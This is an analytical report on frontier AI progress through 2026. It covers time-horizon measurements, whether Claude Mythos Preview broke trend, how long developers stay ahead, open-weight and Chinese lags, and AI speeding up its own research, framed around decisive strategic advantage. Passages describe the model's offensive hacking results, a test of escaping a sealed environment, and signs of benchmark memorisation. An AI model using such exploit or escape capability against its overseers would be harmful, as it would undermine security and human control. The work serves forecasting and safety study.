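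The best reply to Naam is that impossible requests lower an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Some of employees' requests can't be fulfilled by any agent, perhaps because a file is missing or the agent lacks permission to use a system. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent from the earlier example, with its two-hour horizon, must now succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to seven and a half, while its 50% horizon drops only from 120 minutes to 84. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's addendum lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers. METR designs its tasks so that far fewer of them are impossible.

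At a 50% success rate, the gap seems smaller but is still large. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If that figure and Naam's 16 minutes describe the same agents and similar work, a logistic curve through both would cross 50% at a little over two hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, nearly twenty times as long. Part of the remaining difference could come from whose time is counted, because an OpenAI researcher who knows the project would finish a task faster than METR's newcomers.

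Naam's comparison also relies on estimating the METR horizons of recent models from their ECI scores. For the frontier on 1 September, this gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's tasks at that time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody had checked whether the relationship between ECI scores and horizons still held in that range. Naam discusses the choice of the ECI as one of several objections.

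OpenAI had made a more ambitious claim two months earlier. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal itself, so it had an interest in declaring success. Even so, the claim is compatible with Naam's figures, because a researcher who defines the task, checks the work and restarts failed runs can get several days' work out of an agent that couldn't be left to work unsupervised for an hour.

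Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting than his claim about levels. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If that continued, the rapid doubling since 2024 would apply mostly to checkable tasks, and the capabilities relevant to taking power might be growing more slowly. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's latest trend, and a change in the kinds of work employees assign could hide that much growth. If researchers get better at using agents, they will give them harder tasks, and the measured success rate may stay flat while the agents improve.

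## Was Claude Mythos Preview a sudden jump?

Claude Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic but a much smaller one for the field. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, its general capability was about five months ahead of the company's own trend and probably only one or two months ahead of the trend across all developers. The case for a larger jump depends on one skill, turning software flaws into working attacks. The version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of trend at that skill, but OpenAI matched an earlier version within weeks.

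### A restricted release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review that was the first of its kind at the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that the company's safety policy did not require this decision.

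The reason was the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) that developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

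Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. It expected other developers to have models with similar abilities before long.

### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses the same formula, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal. The index covers about 300 models. Only a few benchmarks include both Anthropic's models and other developers' models, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

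Anthropic checked for a change of pace by splitting the trend line for its record-setting models at an earlier release and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The result depended heavily on which release it chose. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with a split at Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of 4.28. With a split at Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. A split at the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a ratio of about 2.

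The 4.28 is the least reliable of the three, because Mythos Preview is the only new model after that split and came out 61 days after Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay that takes its title from this ratio, reads a gain of 7 or 8 points off Anthropic's chart. Over 61 days that is 42 to 48 points a year, well short of 67. The dates matter just as much, since a 7-point gain is about 134 points a year if measured from Opus 4.6 to the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, but would be about 21 if Anthropic had waited until June to announce it.

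The distance above the old trend is a steadier measure. Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits a line of 13.6 points a year to the company's best models up to Opus 4.6, and puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, or about five months of progress. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's score, from a later version of the index, runs from 2.7 points below the central estimate to 3.9 above. If the line is exact, the jump equals about three to nine months of progress.

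AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate only if it equals at least ten years of progress, which at this pace would be 136 points. Mythos Preview exceeded the trend by less than a twentieth of that. Its jump was also smaller than the one to reasoning models in 2024, which equalled about nine months of progress at the slower pace of the time. But developers are often only months apart, so a five-month jump could have given Anthropic a clear lead if it had started level with its strongest rival.

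### Against the whole field

Much of Anthropic's jump was catching up, because it started behind OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that Opus 4.6 scores 156 on Epoch's public index, while a model OpenAI released in early March scores 160.

Anthropic had published only some of the benchmark results that Epoch AI's index needs. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, estimated the model's public score in three ways.

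| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the trend for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and Anthropic reported | 160.4 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same, with a better coding test and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's chart, did a similar conversion. *Claude Mythos #3* reports that he also found that the model broke Anthropic's trend but found no acceleration across the field.

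*Opus 4.7 Part 1* defends comparing Claude models only with one another. That is reasonable for judging whether Anthropic's research has sped up, because rivals' models would only add noise. But decisive strategic advantage depends on how far one developer is ahead of the others, and in general capability Mythos Preview was at most slightly ahead of a model OpenAI had released a month earlier.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

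Measurements of the model's hacking ability disagree much more. *How good is Mythos?* found the model almost exactly on trend on a Microsoft test and on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The analysis pooled these results with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, and put Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead of trend, with 2.6 months at the upper end of its range.

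In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The results disagree partly because they come from different versions of the model. The first outside results, including AISI's, were for an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions in CyberGym limit the achievable score and that the best models are already near that limit, which would hide a jump. In Microsoft's test, models write rules for detecting attacks, so it measures defence. The seven-month figure depends heavily on newer, harder tests of whether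 a model can turn a known flaw into control of a machine. It is probably the better guide to that skill, although an interval of 3 to 13 months leaves the size of the jump very uncertain.

One of AISI's tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, shows how a threshold can exaggerate progress. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. But the average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22, and Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. The April version then finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which every earlier model had failed, in three of ten.

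In Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test left out the sandbox and other defences that protect the real browser.

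The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities made public across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of these flaws an earlier model would have found with the same budget. Curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The model's practical advantage may be that it can often confirm a suspected flaw by writing an exploit, which saves people from checking false alarms.

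UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off a security alert, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Anthropic reports that in another outside test, an early version failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sealed environment. But Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the head of the National Security Agency had told him the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Warner's remark is second-hand, and he did not say what access the model started with.

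### Why was it above the trend?

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said earlier models hadn't helped them much. Anthropic shared more detail with outside reviewers but not with the public, because it considers the research sensitive. It acknowledges that this claim is the part of its case it can least support publicly.

The model's larger size is another likely cause of the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information about a new tier of Anthropic models, bigger than the Opus series. Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos Preview took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which the essay says is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts for the industry. If so, the model was unusually large for Anthropic but not for a leading developer, which fits a jump that stands out only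 against Anthropic's own record.

Opus 4.7's score gives some support to the size explanation. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, but it scored only 1 point above the old line. If the research advances worked equally well at any size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But Anthropic may have settled Opus 4.7's design before making those advances, or used them only in the larger model.

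The choice of benchmarks could also have inflated the jump. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, so its score depends on only a few hard ones. Anthropic warns that a different but equally reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. A company may also train harder for the skills it tests internally.

The clearest reason for caution is Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI had shown that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, often because the marking rejected correct answers. A model that had not seen the answers should therefore score at most about 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend for that test. It must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests that it had seen some answers in training. Anthropic says memorisation was not the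 main reason for the improvement.

The size of the lead is also uncertain because *How good is Mythos?* dates Mythos Preview by its announcement to a small group, but every other model by its general release. Other companies also give selected customers early access, often several weeks before general release. If Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of the field, this difference in dating could explain much of its apparent lead.

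### What came next

If Mythos Preview had started a much faster trend, later models should have moved further and further from the old trend line. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, and a public version, Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 2.4 points in 63 days. The old rate of 13.6 points a year would also have produced a gain of about 2.4 points in that time.

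Anthropic concludes that its old trend continued, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, although the tasks were too easy for METR to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

However, two models nine weeks apart are not enough to rule out a change of slope. At double the old pace, Mythos 5 would have gained 4.7 points, only 2.3 more than it did, and Anthropic's interval for its score extends about 4 points either way. Some of that error should cancel when the two models are compared, because they took many of the same tests. METR estimated in November, from internal data, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace since 2025, so the slope may have changed as well as the level.

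The evidence against the most extreme extrapolation is much stronger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if time horizons began doubling every month, then by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. It described this as unlikely and the jump as a probable outlier. In METR's November results, the best models had time horizons of only about a working week.

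### How long was Anthropic ahead?

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking lasted about three weeks from the announcement, counting only the early version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that by the end of April, AISI had tested GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable of carrying out cyberattacks as Mythos. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model, the lead was about nine weeks. It may have been shorter, because OpenAI could also have been using its model privately. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reporting similar results from the company's own coding model.

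Both models were well above UK AISI's earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, so those tasks can't measure how far ahead it was. But two developers exceeded the trend within weeks of each other, which suggests that the whole field was advancing quickly rather than that one company had discovered something the others lacked.

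The stronger version from April probably kept its lead for longer. In Epoch AI's central estimates, it was seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. A rival that stayed three months ahead of trend would have matched it in early August, four months after the announcement. Given the uncertainty intervals on both estimates, the true lead could have been anything from nothing to about a year. Anthropic kept improving its models in the meantime, with Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, which did at least as well on Anthropic's hacking tests.

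Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale did little to keep similar capabilities from the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, and *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more guidance from its user. Anthropic was more cautious with its own models. Fable 5, which is public, is the same model as Mythos 5 but sends hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic waited until October to open a wider programme through which security professionals can apply for fuller access.

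The restricted period still gave defenders some useful time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. A developer with other aims could have kept such flaws secret and used them to break into rivals' systems. A secret flaw remains useful until somebody else finds or fixes it, so a stock of them could outlast the AI lead that produced it. But rivals with slightly weaker models would have been searching the same software, and earlier models could already find many of the same flaws.

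## How far ahead has any developer been, and for how long?

Since 2022, only OpenAI has held a public lead of about a year, with GPT-4. Rivals have since usually needed two to four months to match the best public model. By December 2026, the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were so close that which one ranked first depended on the test. Chinese developers have mostly needed six to nine months to pass an American record. These figures cover only released models, and companies have sometimes had a better model in-house for three months or more.

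### Time at the top

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader by July 2026 and a median lead of about seven weeks.

But a model also loses the top spot when its own developer releases a better one. In the scores Epoch AI collected in September, only nine of the 17 changes in the top model moved the lead from one company to another. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026, including three later runs of about six to seven months.

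The time rivals needed to catch up is a better measure of a lead. The table gives two calculations of it from the same scores, because a difference of less than a point is well within the margin of error.

| Record-setting model | Released | First rival within 1 point | First rival ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11.6 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 11.6 months (Claude 3 Opus) |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) |
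| o1 | December 2024 | 2.3 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3.4 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.8 months (Grok 4) | 7.1 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.8 months (Claude Opus 4.8) | 3.2 months (Claude Fable 5) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 1.5 months (Claude Fable 5) | 1.5 months (Claude Fable 5) |

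o3's seven-month lead is misleading, since xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in July 2025. GPT-4's one-year lead is uncertain because Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its 90% interval, Anthropic caught up within five months. If it was at the top, no developer caught up for about fifteen months.

### The standings in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for which Lee reported a score of 166 points, took the lead from Claude Fable 5. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 at 166.

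Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive, so GPT-6 Astra could gain those three points without improving. For the same reason, figures from different dates shouldn't be mixed. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, now puts the frontier at 174, but it also puts GPT-4 at 122 rather than 126. By its count, the lead has changed companies 12 times.

The order of the two newest leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, varies from test to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but rate it poorly at software engineering. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), ranks Google's new model third on its index, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks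 earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had topped that index while only selected customers could use it.

A developer's lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing, and a single release can then eliminate it. In mid-August, Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed more than five months before. Seven weeks later, Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon, which was within 3 points of the leaders. Google had been behind partly because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line, and it had not released a larger Pro model since February.

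### Turning points into months

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and it scored 139.7. That was 3 points behind the best public model, o1, which had come out 34 days earlier and scored 142.7.

One method goes across the graph. It stays at R1's score and looks back for the date when the frontier passed that level. The frontier did so on the day of o1's release, so R1 was 34 days behind. The other method goes up the graph. It stays at R1's release date and measures the distance to the frontier, which was 2.95 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year,

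2.95 / 14 × 12 ≈ 2.5 months

The answers differ because the frontier rises in steps. It went from o1-mini's 136.6 to o1's 142.7 in one release, and R1's score is about halfway between those scores. If the frontier had climbed steadily over the 96 days between the two releases, it would have reached R1's level at the end of October, and R1 would have been 2.7 months behind by both measures, give or take a week.

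Both methods measure a backward-looking gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. DeepSeek came within a point of o1 in late May 2025, 5.3 months after o1's release, and passed it only in late September, after 9.4 months. So one could call DeepSeek either one month or nine months behind OpenAI, using the same index and the same OpenAI model. The forward-looking gap matters more for a decisive advantage because it is how long the leader has something the follower lacks. Nobody can measure it until the follower has caught up.

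### Open-weight and Chinese models

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Closed models run only on computers their developers control or approve. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026.

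The four-month figure comes from a generous test. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results, recalculates the scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats the leading model in at least 5% of the samples. The lag would be six months if the open model needed the higher central score. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by about the same amount.

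A separate analysis by Epoch AI compares countries. Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and up to December 2025 Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so they overlap with the open-weight group that was three months behind. The Chinese lag is longer partly because this analysis treats two models as equal only if they are within a point of each other, which is usually stricter than the 5% test, and partly because the open-weight group includes American models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was only about a month behind the frontier in July 2024.

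The next table uses Epoch AI's September scores to show how long it took for a Chinese model to pass several American records.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model ahead | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
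| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |

Apart from GPT-4, these leads show no clear trend. R1's success against o1-mini, after four months, was unusually quick.

Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, concluded in April 2026 that the gap between U.S. and Chinese models had largely closed. According to Caixin Global's summary of the report, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 in March, 2.7% more than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0. In February 2025, R1 had trailed o1 by 0.4%.

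These look like Elo ratings, which come from many head-to-head comparisons of two models' answers. If so, the percentages mean very little, because an Elo scale, like the ECI, has an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 1,000 from both ratings would turn the 2.7% into 8.5% without changing anything about the models. The difference of about 40 points is more informative. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison is

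1 / (1 + 10<sup>−40/400</sup>) ≈ 56%

People would therefore prefer the American model's answer only slightly more often than the Chinese model's. The two are nearly equal in how well they satisfy users on typical requests, but there could still be a gap of many months on difficult problems, which most users seldom ask about. Even on Stanford's measure, the gap was larger in March 2026 than it had been for R1 a year earlier.

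The same disagreement appears in estimates for a single model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. scaling01 estimates that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but none of the 35 was a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Artificial Analysis' index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general capability.

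The gap may be wider in skills that matter for security. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Some of those scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its general estimate could be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. And the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

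### How followers catch up

The first lead in reasoning models lasted 130 days, from OpenAI's release of o1 to the release of R1 by DeepSeek, a company with far less computing power. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but o1 showed rivals that training a language model to reason works, so they could commit to that approach without first trying several others. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, a fifth as many as GPT-4. DeepSeek published both R1's parameters and a paper on the training method, so other developers could build on them.

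Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Just before Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, its best model was almost 19 months behind the frontier. Muse Spark cut that lag to less than five months, though Meta also had plenty of money and chips, so the new staff can't account for all of the improvement.

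A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Developers can copy the stronger model's answers or have it grade their own model's answers. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has several times traced large-scale attempts to Chinese laboratories, but outsiders don't know how much these attempts helped. Chinese models have gained faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could catching up being easier than leading, or Chinese developers concentrating on the skills that the index tests. Distillation is also limited to models that followers can access.

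Finally, the leading developers buy from many of the same suppliers. When Nvidia releases a better chip, every American company that can pay for it can buy it. Google has its own chips, but it also supplies them to Anthropic.

### What could make leads longer?

Computing power is the most obvious candidate, especially between countries. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the largest American one. Chinese developers have so far made up for much of this disadvantage. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using perhaps an eleventh of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Catching up may become harder if progress depends more on running large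 numbers of experiments, which a follower can't avoid by reading a rival's paper.

The differences among American companies are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates lasted three years, Anthropic's spending would rise about 2.4-fold relative to OpenAI's. That could matter a good deal, but rivals and governments would see the change early in the companies' accounts.

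Secrecy would hinder almost every way of catching up. If a company kept a new method to itself and used the resulting model only in-house, rivals would have no paper to read and no outputs to train on, and might not know the method existed. The quick response to o1 is therefore weak evidence about how fast rivals would match an unannounced discovery. They might still learn about the method from staff who changed jobs, or discover it independently.

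### Similar discoveries at about the same time

Independent discovery seems to be fairly common. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. If the two efforts had been unrelated, and OpenAI's proof had been equally likely to come on any day in the six months before or after Anthropic's, the chance of both appearing on the same day would have been about one in 365.

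So the timing was probably not a coincidence. The companies may have had models of similar ability and tried them on the same well-known problems. But OpenAI may also have finished its proof earlier and released it because Anthropic had just published one, so we can't tell from the release dates who was first or by how much. Knowing that a proof exists also makes it easier to look for one. Anthropic was the only company with a published proof for less than a day, but that gap reflects when the companies published more than what their models could do.

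Both companies have also found weaknesses in cryptography. They describe restricting access to the findings in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). These findings could be better evidence than the proofs, since neither company could copy a result that the other was keeping secret. However, outsiders don't know whether the two found the same weaknesses, or when. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

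People notice coincidences like these more than discoveries made by only one company. A fair test would list every major AI result before checking who else had it, then count how many a rival matched within a month.

### Models the rankings miss

Public rankings date a model from its release, but its developer has it earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. The company showed results from o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a somewhat different version in April 2025, almost four months later. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a comparable model. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to everyone on 13 October, a much shorter gap, though it presumably used the model internally before that.

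When DeepSeek released R1, a comparison with o1 made it appear 3 points behind OpenAI, but OpenAI had already shown o3 a month earlier. If the early version of o3 was as good as the one OpenAI later released, R1 was over 7 points behind, or about six months of progress instead of two and a half.

Similar gaps may have existed in late 2026, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Linford (2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. That was on 7 November, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, two days later, so the unreleased model may have been one of those. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Both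 models came out within a few months, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

Delays before release distort the apparent lead between two companies only when one waits longer than the other. scaling01 thinks American developers test their models more thoroughly for safety than Chinese ones do, which might add a month to the real gap between the countries. The effect could be much larger between a company that sells everything it builds and one that keeps its best model for its own research. If the second company held each model back for six months, it could be half a year ahead while the two looked level in every public ranking.

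## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. AI agents still do badly at whole research projects, so AI development continues to depend on people.

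The smooth trends since 2022 came from growing numbers of human researchers using growing amounts of compute. Each improvement to AI tends to be harder to find than the last, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that steady hiring and steady growth in compute offset this and kept progress regular. Neither depended directly on how good the models were at research. Once models do a large share of the research, better models bring the next improvement sooner, so progress can accelerate even if hiring and compute don't grow any faster. The smooth trends before then are therefore weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

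The end point of this process would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company has not reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in AI. It can be much smaller than the factor by which AI speeds up one person's work. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous. If the rest of the job takes as long as before, the researcher finishes projects only twice as fast.

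Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's total output. In the example above, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other half of the job would still limit the number of projects. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that coding is partly replacing other kinds of work. The argument depends on the new code being as good and concise as the old. A commenter on Kwa's note suggested instead that teams now write code to test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

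Research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which labour *L* and experiment compute *K* matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ *L*<sup>1/2</sup> × *K*<sup>1/2</sup>

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. Suppose AI makes everyone at a company four times as productive at every task, while the supply of chips stays the same. The pace of software progress then doubles, because it scales with the square root of productivity. But some of the company's overall progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth hasn't sped up. If software had been contributing half of the total, overall progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast (from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5).

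Working backwards from a doubling of overall progress, Cotra estimates that AI must speed up software progress roughly two- to threefold, which takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Her final estimate is about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Under that assumption, a 2.5-fold speed-up in software needs about a sixfold gain in labour, but it needs only a fourfold gain if the exponent on labour is two-thirds.

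### When each improvement makes the next one larger

Two quantities determine whether this process can reinforce itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency speeds up research by a factor *s*, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. But the next doubling needs *f* times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have already been found, so it takes *f*/*s* times as long.

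If *s* is greater than *f*, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. If *s* is smaller, progress slows unless people add more chips. The table uses invented values and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Extra research per doubling (*f*) | Speed-up per doubling (*s*) | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 (compute is no constraint) | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 |
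| 1.5 | 1.41 (labour and compute matter equally) | 6, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.41 (labour and compute matter equally) | 6, 5.1, 4.3, 3.7 |

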